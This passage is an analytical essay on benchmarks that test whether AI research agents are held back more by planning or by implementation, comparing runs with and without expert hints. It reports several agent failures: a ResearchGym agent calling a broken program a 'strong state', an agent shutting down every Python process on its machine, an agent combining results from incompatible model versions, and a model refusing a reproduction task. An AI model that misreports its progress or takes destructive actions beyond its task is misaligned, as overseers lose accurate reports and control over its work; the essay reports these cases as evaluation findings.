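| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 78.1% | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 40.6% | 68.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |

For all five models, *d* is below *e*, so lacking what the notes supply now limits them more than coding does, though the difference is slight for Opus 4.8. Most of these figures come from single runs. The tests have changed too much since 2024 to show clearly whether the limit has moved from coding to planning.

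The notes also supply more than a plan. Hu and colleagues examined 31 functions that at least two of three leading models got wrong without the notes and right with them. In some cases the models couldn't reconstruct a long derivation, or got a specialised fact wrong. In another, the problem statement gave an unusual version of a standard method, but all three models used the textbook version anyway until the notes repeated the equations. For a simulation of molecular motion, the models chose the right method but made small bookkeeping errors, such as halving a time step twice. The notes helped them avoid these errors, so part of the rise comes from better implementation.

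*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller benefit. Its 102 tasks come from 44 published papers in fields such as chemistry and geography, and each asks for a complete program that analyses real data. Experts supplied up to three pieces of knowledge per task, each an explanation of a term, a formula or an example of how to use a software tool. Counting the best of three runs on each task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 32.4% without this knowledge and 34.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. Letting the model run its program and correct the errors helped far more. When it couldn't do this, it solved 17.7% of the tasks without the experts' knowledge and 21.6% with it.

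The experts' advice even lowered the share of Claude's programs that ran without errors, from 92.2% to 86.3%. Chen and colleagues found that the experts often recommended specialised tools that the models were less proficient with than the basic ones they would otherwise have used, so the models called functions incorrectly or invented ones that didn't exist. The simple model leaves out this handicap, where an agent implements an expert's plan worse than its own. Part of the fall is harmless, however, because some of the programs written without advice ran without errors but produced an empty figure.

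Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this comparison with newer models. The latest public leaderboard scores are from Princeton University's *HAL*, which has paused adding new models. On its *ScienceAgentBench* ranking, o3 is first with 33.3%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 30.4%. It is unclear from the ranking whether the agents received the experts' knowledge. These scores come from single runs of models released by August 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

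### Differences from research tasks

In all of these benchmarks, someone had solved the task before the agent tried it. An expert advising on an open research question can't guarantee that their plan will work, so the agent's success rate with the plan also depends on whether the plan is sound. Suppose an agent has *d* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, and the expert's plans are sound only 60% of the time. The agent succeeds in 15% of runs unaided and 30% with the expert's plan. Someone who assumed the expert was always right would calculate *e* as 0.3 and *d* as 0.5, and would wrongly conclude that coding was a bigger limitation than planning.

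Quick tests also make a good plan less valuable, because an agent can try many plans and keep whichever one works. With PlanSearch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a correct program for 77.0% of contest problems within 200 attempts, whereas no tested model solved more than 41.4% with a single attempt. An agent with ten hours to train a model, as in PostTrainBench, may have time for only a few serious attempts. An expert's plan could therefore help more in research than it does on these benchmarks, if the agent can carry it out.

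Implementation is also harder to check in research. When a contest program gives the wrong output, the test immediately shows that there is an error, though not whether it is in the algorithm or the code. A training script with a subtle bug can run to the end and produce a plausible but mediocre score. The agent may then abandon a good plan because it didn't notice the bug.

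## How much the hint says: from one sentence to a full paper

Each detail added to a hint removes a decision the agent would otherwise make. Given a single sentence like "use reinforcement learning", the agent still has to choose the algorithm and settings and fit them into the existing program. Pseudocode, which outlines a program's steps but can't be run, specifies the algorithm and much of the code's structure. A full paper adds most of the settings, but it rarely explains how the code is organised. The table shows roughly what each kind of hint supplies.

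| Hint | Idea | Algorithm | Settings | Code structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| One paragraph | Yes | In part | Rarely | No |
| Pseudocode | Yes | Yes | Some | Mostly |
| Full paper | Yes | Yes | Most | In part |
| Full paper and incomplete code | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but the missing parts |

Many benchmarks give hints at only one level of detail, such as one paragraph in ResearchGym or a full paper in InnovationEval. To measure how detail affects results, researchers have to give the same agents more and less detailed versions of the same plan.

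### One record in three formats

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) did this with tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small version of the language model GPT-2 as fast as possible on one machine with eight graphics processors. A run ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three, and the training script behind each record is public.

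Each task gives the agent the script for one record and asks it to match the next. Zhao and colleagues left out a record that came entirely from upgrading a software library, which left 19 tasks. They scored the agent by the share of the speed-up it recovered:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

An agent scores 0% if it leaves the script unchanged and 100% if it matches the new record. The agents worked with no hint, with pseudocode, with a prose description, or with a "mini-paper". Some runs combined the pseudocode with the prose description, or used all three.

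In the first task, the record fell from 45 to 31.4 minutes. The competition's summary of the change is "Tuned learning rate & rotary embeddings". The original script conveys word order by adding a learned vector for each position in the text. Rotary embeddings instead take the vectors that the model compares when it relates one word to another, and rotate each by an angle that depends on its position. An agent with only this summary would know to tune the learning rate and use rotary embeddings, but not what the new learning rate should be or that the record also depended on other changes.

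The pseudocode hint outlines a rotary module and a function that splits each vector into halves and rotates them. It names the old position matrix to delete and gives the factor for scaling each layer's output. It also raises the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) from 32 to 64. It includes a schedule in which the learning rate rises, stays constant and then falls, but doesn't give the rate's value.

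The prose version covers mostly the same changes and explains the purpose of each. It only outlines the rotation, but it does give the new learning rate, 0.0018 instead of 0.0015. The mini-paper has an abstract, formulas and fragments of code. It repeats the new learning rate and adds that the rate should rise over the first 256 steps and fall over the last 2,000.

The pseudocode is stronger on code structure and the prose is stronger on settings, so the three formats don't form a simple scale from less detail to more. The hints also contain mistakes and distractions. The prose wrongly calls the change from 0.0015 to 0.0018 a threefold increase. Both the prose and the pseudocode list periodic saving of the model, which doesn't speed up training and which agents had to keep switched off under the task's rules. The mini-paper reports results for two sizes of model, although DeepSeek-R1, the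 language model that drafted it, had only the code, a change log and the other two hints to work from. People checked and edited the drafts, but some errors evidently remained.

### What each format recovered

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in five scaffolds, which differed in how they chose an earlier attempt to improve or debug. They ran every combination three times on each task, for a total of 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows the share recovered with hints, averaged over the five scaffolds.

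| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and prose | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 23% |

Only o3-mini gained much from a single hint. With pseudocode, it recovered at least 21 points more than with no hint. The mini-papers were supposed to include the pseudocode, yet o3-mini recovered far less with one than with the pseudocode alone. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, but improved when it had all three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini handles long prompts less well and that R1 benefits from them. This fits the results, but they didn't test it separately, for example with a placebo hint of the same length.

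The averages for Gemini and Claude are also misleading, because most of their runs achieved little. When Zhao and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the results, both models scored close to zero. Gemini's programs crashed less often than the others', but they often left out the faster methods in the hints. Claude produced some large improvements, but many of its programs crashed.

All the hints describe changes that had already worked, so a shortfall can't come from a bad idea. The best combination, o3-mini with all three hints in one scaffold, recovered only 46%. This is good evidence that implementation limited these agents, although faults in the hints may explain some of the shortfall.

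Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, o3-mini had all three hints for each record but had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human script. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it had recovered 60% of the second. The other experiment used a record that relied on FlexAttention, a software module so new that the models might not have known it. Adding a guide with examples lowered o3-mini's score on that record from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

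The rise over unaided runs measures the combined effect of the hint and a change in instructions. Agents without a hint were instructed to think of ideas, break them into steps and write their own pseudocode before coding, while agents with a hint were instructed to implement the supplied ideas, with no planning stage. The models may also have seen some of the records in their training data, which would raise the unaided scores and make the hints look less useful.

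### Newer agents without hints

Agents in 2026 do much better on a related competition without any hint. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models 153 times on the speedrun's optimizer track. An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to a model's weights. The track counts the training steps needed to reach the target loss, rather than the time. Agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which the competition had yet to accept, needed 2,600. The agents had no internet access and knew only that a better method existed.

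In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 was next with 53.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

The unhinted agents' scores of 20% and, a year later, over 80% measure different things, so they don't show how much agents improved in that year. In the 2025 benchmark, an agent could gain by changing the model's design or making the program run faster on the hardware. On the optimizer track, it may change only the optimizer, the training schedules, the initial weights and some settings, and the duration of each step doesn't matter. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), the study's author, calls this track more like research because the aim is to find the best method, however long it takes to run.

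The two studies also used different gaps. Prime Intellect measured progress across one gap of 690 steps. Zhao and colleagues averaged progress across 19 gaps and weighted each equally, although the first was almost 14 minutes and the last less than four seconds. An agent that found several easy improvements could close much of a single wide gap but might still fail on many of the 19 tasks, because their starting scripts already contained the easy ones.

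Fable 5 also had far more time. Its best run lasted 8.7 days and included 811 experiments. After 24 hours it had reached 3,010 steps, closing 41% of the gap. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, whereas the 2025 figures are averages over all runs. Two runs of the same model could be about 54 steps apart after a day, or 8% of the gap, so choosing the best one makes a noticeable difference.

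Results on the original timed track are mixed. In NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology that Prime Intellect cites, agents worked for about 2.7 days without internet access and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted four recent records by AI agents on the public leaderboard by April 2026.

An agent that can read other contestants' entries also gets a kind of hint. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an account of earlier runs on the optimizer track, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. Prime Intellect later suspected that the agents in its earlier experiments had focused too much on existing entries, so it cut off internet access. The newer Opus 4.8 then reached only 3,018. Losing access to other people's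 ideas may explain some of this difference, but the earlier project also used far more computing time, about 10,000 training runs between two agents.

Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new, and that the models differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one test or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalisation, a useful technique, because of errors in its code. A one-sentence hint naming the technique would have added little, because the agent had already thought of it. Working pseudocode might have prevented the errors. But Prime Intellect didn't run the agents with hints, so we don't know whether either hint would have helped.

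### More detail about an idea the agent already has

In *RExBench*, Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving agents more detail about the same idea. In each of the benchmark's 12 tasks, an agent has to extend a published study using the paper, its code and an expert's instructions for the extension. For example, one study tested whether a language model can learn an invented word from a definition. The extension replaces the invented words with real English ones, some common and some rare, to see whether their existing meanings interfere.

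Every run therefore includes a plan, even without further hints. The first level of hints helps the agent find what it needs, for instance by naming the function to edit or the file that describes the settings. The second level adds step-by-step instructions based on an expert's solution. An agent succeeds if its code's results match those of the expert's code or, where results vary between runs, fall within a narrow range around them.

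The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold, succeeded in 33% of its runs without the extra hints and 43% with them, a gain of about six successes in 60 runs (five per task). GPT-5 also reached 43% with hints. Since the agents already had the idea, this improvement came from help with implementation. Agents that never succeeded on their own tended to gain less, which suggests that they lacked the skill to use the advice.

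The second level of hints could also hurt performance. In a task based on the board game Othello, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time, both without hints and with the first level. With the second level, it failed every time because the step-by-step instructions called for a helper function it couldn't use correctly, though it had previously written equivalent code itself. The instructions were sound, since Claude Sonnet 4 always succeeded when following them. As in ScienceAgentBench, expert advice led a model away from code it could already write.

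The agents in this study couldn't run Python code, so they couldn't test and fix their work. Edwards and colleagues examined 24 failures in which the two best agents' code ran but gave the wrong result, and judged that 16 needed only a small local correction. Agents that could test their code might fix some of these themselves, so the hints might help them less.

### Leakage

Suppose an agent plans well half the time (*d* = 0.5) and implements 40% of sound plans correctly (*e* = 0.4). Unaided, it succeeds in 20% of runs. A sentence that gives it a sound idea raises this to 40%, provided it can work out the rest. Pseudocode supplies the same idea but also makes the coding easier. If the agent then implements 60% of sound plans correctly, it succeeds in 60% of runs. Of the 40-point rise over the unaided rate, 20 points come from the better plan and 20 from the easier coding, which is leakage.

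Leakage can also reverse the conclusion about which ability limits the agent more. An experimenter who knew only the two success rates, 20% and 60%, would calculate *e* as 0.6 and *d* as 0.33, and would conclude that planning was the greater limitation. The greater limitation was actually coding, because *e* without the pseudocode is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5.

A rise in score from pseudocode is therefore weaker evidence of poor planning than the same rise from one sentence. A small rise, however, is more informative when the hint is pseudocode. A one-sentence hint may barely help because the agent already had the idea or because it needed a fuller explanation. But if pseudocode barely helps and the score stays low, the agent is very likely struggling with implementation, since it had both a sound plan and help with the code. Gemini's results on the speedrun tasks fit this pattern.

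The results for o3-mini suggest that the pseudocode hints leaked some of the implementation. The prose hints contain mostly the same ideas as the pseudocode and sometimes more of the settings, yet o3-mini recovered 20% with prose and 41% with pseudocode. No agent recovered more than 20% without hints, so much of the benefit of pseudocode probably came from its outline of the code. R1 drafted the pseudocode from the exact differences between the old and new scripts. R1 was told to avoid implementation details, but the example for the first record still specifies which parts to delete and includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

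Even a short hint can leak implementation details, but a specific setting is sometimes part of the plan. The competition's whole summary of one record is "Lower logit softcap from 30 to 15". The softcap limits how extreme the model's scores for the next word can be. Choosing the new value was the discovery, so a hint without it would no longer contain the plan. The exact learning rate in the first record was less essential to the idea. Whoever writes the hints has to decide for each task which details belong to the idea, ideally before seeing how the agents perform.

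### Removing working code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that starts with a published paper and its complete working code, then removes functions one at a time. The agent has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of the original code's. The benchmark uses 85 functions from four machine-learning papers, with the numerical results deleted from the papers' text so that agents can't copy them.

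Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. With five missing, most models passed almost none. The functions averaged only 26 lines. If they were independent and equally difficult, a 36.5% pass rate for one would imply about 13% for two, somewhat higher than the actual 9.6%. The functions may depend on each other, and each run was limited to 30 minutes, 50 actions and one dollar, so runs with more missing functions had less time, fewer actions and less money for each one.

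With one function missing, GPT-4o often did fairly well without the paper, because the remaining code showed what the function had to do. Its performance suffered more without the paper as more code was removed. Working code can therefore contain a large part of the plan, so an agent that starts from an expert's script, as in the speedrun tasks, gets some guidance even in a run that counts as unaided.

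Debugging also made a large difference. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks when it could choose its actions and respond to errors, but 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time. An experiment that gives agents a sound plan but no chance to debug will probably underestimate how well they can implement the plan.

### Giving agents the full paper

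A full paper is the most detailed plan in common use. It includes the method, most of the settings and the results that a correct implementation should produce. Even with all this, agents in early 2025 fell far short of replicating machine-learning research. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to replicate 20 papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21.0% of the available credit.

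*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) extended the test to other sciences, with 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics. Each task provides a paper, instructions on which experiment to reproduce, and the specialist software required. Agents had between 4 and 72 hours. To stop agents from submitting saved or copied results, the evaluators deleted all the output of each agent's program and reran the program. They scored the new results against a hidden list of criteria, with a median of 38 per task. A score above 90% counted as a full reproduction.

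GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 studies. Fable 5.1 reproduced 12 and Fable 5 reproduced 11, counting the runs in which Opus 5 took over because a Fable model refused the task. Seventy-one of the studies were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents. Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

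The criteria cover three stages. Modelling means setting up the right scientific system, execution means running the calculations properly, and validation means showing that the results support the paper's claim. The agents averaged 63% for modelling, 62% for execution and 43% for validation.

A low validation score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is bad at checking results, because an earlier mistake can make the final result wrong. Huang (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, a Chinese press report on the benchmark, describes GPT-6 Astra's attempt to simulate eight antennas in a mobile phone. The agent copied an important dimension from the paper into a settings file but never applied it to the simulated structure. The simulation ran normally and some results met the requirements, but the design failed the main performance checks. In another antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash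 corrected the direction of a connection after its last complete run and submitted the work without running everything again. It also failed to square a term in a formula.

Earlier mistakes don't explain all the failures, however. In 304 attempts, agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these attempts reached full reproduction. The average validation score across the 304 was 58%. Full reproduction requires passing almost every criterion, so an agent can do most of the work well and still fall short. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten models tested, also judged the criteria that required scientific interpretation, which makes small differences between models less certain.

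These are mostly failures of implementation, but even a full paper can leave out part of the plan. Wu and colleagues note that papers often omit choices that specialists make from experience, such as how precise a calculation needs to be. An agent that chooses wrongly may have written correct code and lacked only knowledge of the field. As with PaperBench, every agent had the paper, so the results don't show how much having the paper helped.

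## Telling agents the method that a published paper found

To measure how much it helps an agent to be told a paper's method, researchers also need runs in which the agent isn't told. Several teams have taken a recent paper, removed its new method from the code, and asked an agent to find one that works as well. They then tell the same agent the method and run it again.

### How the design works

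Researchers start with a recent paper whose result a program can score. The paper's public code usually contains the data, the scoring scripts, the new method and some older methods for comparison. The researchers delete the new method and leave the rest working. They use the best older method as the baseline and the paper's result as the reference.

The agent receives the remaining code and a description of the goal, the limits and the baseline's score. In the hinted run, it also receives a description of the deleted method.

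The deleted method is a sound plan because it has already worked in the code the agent starts from. Researchers can confirm this by restoring the method and checking that it reproduces the published score.

The design depends on the agent not knowing the paper. If the agent saw it during training or can find it online, its "unaided" run already includes the hint. The remaining code also gives some guidance, and the agent might only adjust the older methods in it.

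### ResearchGym's five tasks

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five such tasks, built from papers that won distinctions at machine-learning and language-technology conferences in 2025. The researchers began with 1,387 papers, used a language model and automatic filters to cut these to 90, and chose the final five by hand. They restored each deleted method to check that it still gave roughly the published score, and people looked through the remaining code for clues to the solution. The agents could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

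The tasks cover quite different problems:

- **Continual learning:** teaching an image classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones.
- **Materials text:** splitting scientific text into pieces so that a language model can handle the names of materials.
- **Image and text retrieval:** matching pictures with captions when the searches differ from the training data.
- **Time-series explanation:** finding which parts of a series of measurements led a model to its prediction.
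- **Replay buffers:** training a program to control simulated robots by reusing its past experience.

Each task has one primary sub-task and several others, which usually pose the same problem on different data. There are 39 sub-tasks in total. The main agent used GPT-5 and had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model use. It attempted each task three times unaided and once with a hint that described the central idea of the published method without code, settings or implementation details.

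The table shows normalised scores on the primary sub-tasks, where 1 matches the published method. The baseline column shows the normalised score of the older method that the agent received with the code.

| Task | Baseline | Unaided, mean of three | Unaided, best of three | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.99 | 0.403 | 0.943 | 0.885 |
| Materials text | 0.99 | 0.165 | 0.494 | 0.829 |
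| Image and text retrieval | 0.98 | 0.626 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.96 | 0.635 | 1.072 | No valid result |
| Replay buffers | 0.83 | 0.141 | 0.343 | 0.021 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.394 | 0.763 | 0.533 |

Only one of the 15 unaided runs beat the baseline. That run, on time-series explanation, also beat the published method on one of two measures, 0.589 to 0.463, but scored 0.525 on the other, below the baseline's 0.573. The agent had found a different idea from the paper's, so the published method isn't the only good plan for a task.

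### The five hinted runs

In continual learning, the published method is a form of LoRA, the technique the agent used in the HumanEval run. The hint was that this version separates the direction of each weight update from its size. The agent implemented this faithfully and reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the published method. It ran out of time before finishing the other sub-tasks.

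The hint did change what the agent tried. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 other runs on this task and found that all of them combined LoRA with a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier categories. The runs gave their methods different names, but the ideas were nearly the same, which is direct evidence of narrow planning. Yet the best unaided run, which also used this method, reached 80.4%, slightly more than the hinted run with the award-winning idea.

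The hint seemed to help most on the materials text task. Two of the three unaided runs produced no valid result on the primary sub-task, and the third scored 0.494. The hinted run completed the primary tests and scored 0.829, still below the baseline. But it is unclear how much of the published method the agent used. The original researchers collected thousands of documents, made a new dataset and trained a model on it. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the agents always resorted to rules for matching text patterns and never showed that they could build a large dataset.

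In image and text retrieval, the hinted agent ranked the right caption first for 80.6% of images and the right image first for 62.3% of captions on one dataset. It never ran the tests on another dataset, which involves matching descriptions to photographs of people. In time-series explanation, the hinted agent produced valid results for 71% of the sub-tasks but none for the primary one.

The replay-buffer task is the clearest example of an agent understanding a plan but failing to carry it out. The learning program stores its past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. The published method adds artificial experience generated by a diffusion model (the kind of model behind many image programs), which is steered towards the most useful situations. The agent's written plan described all this correctly, including three ways to measure usefulness, but its generator had produced no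 artificial experience at any checkpoint.

The agent didn't notice. It checked a stalled training job more than 55 times in a row, although the log showed the same line each time. It also had errors with image data and missing software components. Late in the run, it said its program was in a "strong state" when the average return (the measure of how well the simulated robots performed) was about 17. The final average was 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline and 4,102 for the published method.

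The unaided runs on this task averaged 580, and the best reached 1,407. Most of them used a simpler method that reused the most informative past experiences more often. So the hint may have hurt by leading the agent to a method it couldn't code, much as experts' recommendations of specialised tools did in ScienceAgentBench.

The low score may also be partly due to the command for running experiments in the background, which the hinted agent used to monitor its job. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested such a tool separately, in a modified scaffold without hints, and the agent averaged only 0.132 because it coordinated its jobs badly. If the ordinary unaided runs lacked this tool, the hint wasn't the only difference between the two conditions.

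### Does the hint show that execution is the bottleneck?

Garikaparthi and colleagues reason that if the hint substantially improved results, the bottleneck was probably choosing an idea, and if results stayed similar, it was probably execution. They conclude that execution is the stronger bottleneck, because the agent did poorly even with an idea known to work.

Their own averages fit the rule less neatly. With the hint, the mean score rose by about a third, from 0.394 to 0.533, and the share of completed sub-tasks rose from 26.5% to 56.2%. But the best of three unaided runs averaged 0.763, well above the hinted score, so the hint's apparent effect depends heavily on which unaided figure it is compared with.

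| Comparison | Unaided | With hint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three, all five tasks | 0.394 | 0.533 | +0.139 |
| Mean of three, four tasks with a hinted result | 0.334 | 0.666 | +0.332 |
| Mean of valid runs only, same four tasks | 0.494 | 0.666 | +0.172 |
| Best of three, same four tasks | 0.686 | 0.666 | −0.020 |
| Best of three, all five tasks | 0.763 | 0.533 | −0.230 |

The hinted average of 0.533 counts the missing time-series result as zero. Dropping that task makes the hint look much more useful, but it excludes a task because the hinted agent failed at it. The unaided average also counts missing results as zero (two runs on materials text and one on retrieval), so the first row treats both conditions alike. The third row does too, because it leaves out failed runs on both sides, but it measures only the quality of the results that were produced.

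Comparing one hinted run with the best of three unaided runs favors the unaided runs. If the hint had no effect, the hinted run would have a one-in-four chance of being the best of the four runs on a task, and would come out on top in about one task in five. This matches the result with materials text, so the "best" rows are no evidence that the hint did harm. A fair comparison would need three hinted runs as well.

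The mean is the fairer basis for comparison, but it is very noisy. In continual learning, the unaided runs averaged 30.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 37.4 points, so a single good or bad run can completely change a task's result. One hinted run per task is too few to tell whether a rise of 0.139 is real.

The rise in completed sub-tasks is inconclusive too, because a sub-task counts as complete if it has a valid result, however poor. The hinted agent completed 67% of the replay-buffer sub-tasks, twice the unaided rate, with a generator that produced no data. The counts are also uncertain, since for the hinted run on continual learning the paper's text gives five of ten sub-tasks but its table gives 17%.

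The baseline scores support the conclusion better. An agent that resubmitted the older method it was given would have averaged 0.95, so a perfect implementation of the published idea would have added only about 0.05. Almost all of the gap between 0.394 and 1 comes from runs that did worse than code the agent already had. In continual learning, the published method beats the baseline's accuracy by 1.3 points, but the hinted run fell 8.2 points below the baseline, so the losses from implementation hid any gain from the idea.

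The normalised score is therefore also a poor measure of ideas, because it mostly reflects whether the agent got something working. A rise from 0.394 to 0.533 could occur because the agent had a clear task to start on and wasted less time, even if the idea it was given was no better than its own.

Counting successes avoids some of these problems. If success means beating the baseline, the agent succeeded in one of 15 unaided runs (6.7%) and none of the five hinted runs. Under the two-probability model, planning would be the bigger limitation only if the true hinted success rate were above 26%, the square root of 6.7%. An agent with a true rate of 26% would still fail all five runs about 22% of the time, so these results are only weak evidence that coding is the bigger limitation.

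The logs also contain failures that better ideas would not have prevented. In one Claude Code run with Opus 4.5 on continual learning, marked as hinted in its file name, the training job stopped writing to its log. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the log at least six times, noticed that its timestamp hadn't changed, and decided that the computer was probably slow to save the output. Another run in that series ended when the agent, trying to clean up duplicate programs, shut down every Python process on the machine, including its own.

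### More time and other agents

Too little time could also cause poor results. To test this, Garikaparthi and colleagues took the best unaided run on each task and let it continue for another 12 hours with another $10. Scores didn't improve. Most runs had levelled off after about nine hours, and the agents spent the extra time on retries, debugging and experiments similar to earlier ones.

This makes it unlikely that the agents simply lacked time, but a larger budget might still help. The researchers extended runs that had already settled on a method and accumulated a long record of earlier work, which seemed to make the agents less reliable. The best run also had the least room to improve. An agent that knew from the start that it had 24 hours might choose a more ambitious plan.

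Changing the model and scaffold made more difference than giving a hint. GPT-5.2-Codex, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, averaged 0.621 without a hint and completed 62.6% of the sub-tasks, both higher than GPT-5 with one. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute this to its strong debugging and engineering. It also had twice the time and money from the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate engineering skill. Claude Code averaged only 0.240, partly because it had valid primary results on just two tasks. On retrieval, it combined the best numbers from two incompatible versions of its model, so the researchers rejected the result.

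These are all 2025 models, and ResearchGym tested hints only with GPT-5. The results are evidence about that generation of agents, whose unaided runs often produced nothing to score.

### Where the revealed solution lowered scores

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design with 20 tasks from 14 papers about language models. Its agents work in software that is also called ResearchGym but is unrelated to the five-task benchmark. Below, "ResearchGym" means only the benchmark.

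The tasks fall into six groups. Three involve data: finding or making a dataset, filtering one, and adding to one. Two involve designing part of a training algorithm: the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, or the reward for reinforcement learning. In the sixth, the agent builds a scaffold for another model. Most tasks allow between 5 and 48 hours, often with eight or more GPUs.

A score near 0 matches the baseline, and a score of about 80 matches the reference solution. The hints reveal that solution, and Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed a hint could get about 80% of the score.

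One task concerns GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries each question several times and learns from its better answers. During training, the model's answers often become too similar too early, so it stops exploring. GRPO limits how much one update can raise or lower the probability of each word or word piece. The hint is to loosen the limit on increases, and it includes the formula and the name of the function to edit. Naming the function leaks a little of the implementation, though the task description had already named the file.

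In the conference version of the paper, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare Claude Sonnet 4, their best agent, with and without the hints. The scores are for the agent's last submission on each task.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Without solution | With solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 4 | 25.5 | 15.2 | −10.3 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 30.9 | 16.9 | −14.0 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.7 | 1.0 | −21.7 |
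| Loss design | 3 | 13.0 | 22.7 | +9.7 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.6 | 15.1 | +3.5 |
| Scaffold construction | 3 | 36.6 | 21.0 | −15.6 |
| All tasks | 20 | 24.0 | 13.9 | −10.1 |

The simple model doesn't fit this result, because dividing the unaided score by the hinted score gives *d* = 1.73, and *d* is a probability, so it can't be above 1. Either the agent implements the revealed solutions worse than its own plans, or the differences are largely noise.

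Wu and colleagues favour the first explanation for the data tasks. They argue that loss and reward design require exploration, so knowing the solution lets the agent skip the hard part and concentrate on implementation. They say the bottleneck in data work is coding. The agent copies the solution too rigidly and makes small scripting errors that ruin the result, whereas the simpler method it would have chosen itself works.

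An early version of the benchmark provides some support for this. Even the best model couldn't generate and save training data correctly, so the researchers added helper scripts to the data augmentation tasks. An agent with that weakness could easily fail at a more complicated procedure.

But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the reason Wu and colleagues give for agents generally doing better on data than on algorithms. They say that data work tolerates minor errors, while a small mistake in a loss or reward can wreck the training. If so, errors in copying a solution should have done the most damage in loss and reward design, but scores rose there. The first explanation also doesn't cover scaffold construction, where scores fell on all three tasks.

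The amount of new code might explain the pattern better. The GRPO hint changes one formula in one function. An agent that has to generate thousands of training examples, check them and train on them has many more chances to make mistakes. Comparing the length of the code needed for each hint with the change in score would test this.

### Two tasks and one run each

The results for individual tasks make the overall fall less convincing. Scores rose on six tasks, fell on nine and stayed at zero on five. Two tasks account for two thirds of the overall fall. One involved choosing 800 mathematics problems from 10,000 for training, and its score fell from 81.4 to 29.5. The other involved making data to teach a model how people's mental states change, and its score fell from 86.3 to 5.0. Without these two tasks, the average fall would be about 4 points instead of 10.

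The rise in loss and reward design also depends on very few tasks. Agents scored zero on two of the five both times, and the GRPO task, which went from 4.5 to 29.4, accounted for more than two thirds of the gain.

The comparison uses one run per condition, and scores on these tasks can vary from near zero to full marks. GLM-4.5, for example, scored 85 on a task where all the other models scored zero. Some of Claude's high unaided scores were probably lucky, and a second run would tend to score lower even without a hint. The data and scaffold tasks had the highest unaided averages, so this effect could lower their scores the most.

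The lower scores may also be related to shorter running times. On the task about mental states, the unaided agent worked for five and a half hours, while the hinted agent stopped after 40 minutes. The hinted run was shorter on six of the nine tasks where the score fell, and longer on five of the six where it rose. Perhaps an agent that already has the answer submits its first attempt without trying to improve it. Or some runs may have failed early, causing both the short time and the low score. Neither explanation fits the task of choosing mathematics problems, where the hinted run took longer, 14 hours compared with 11.

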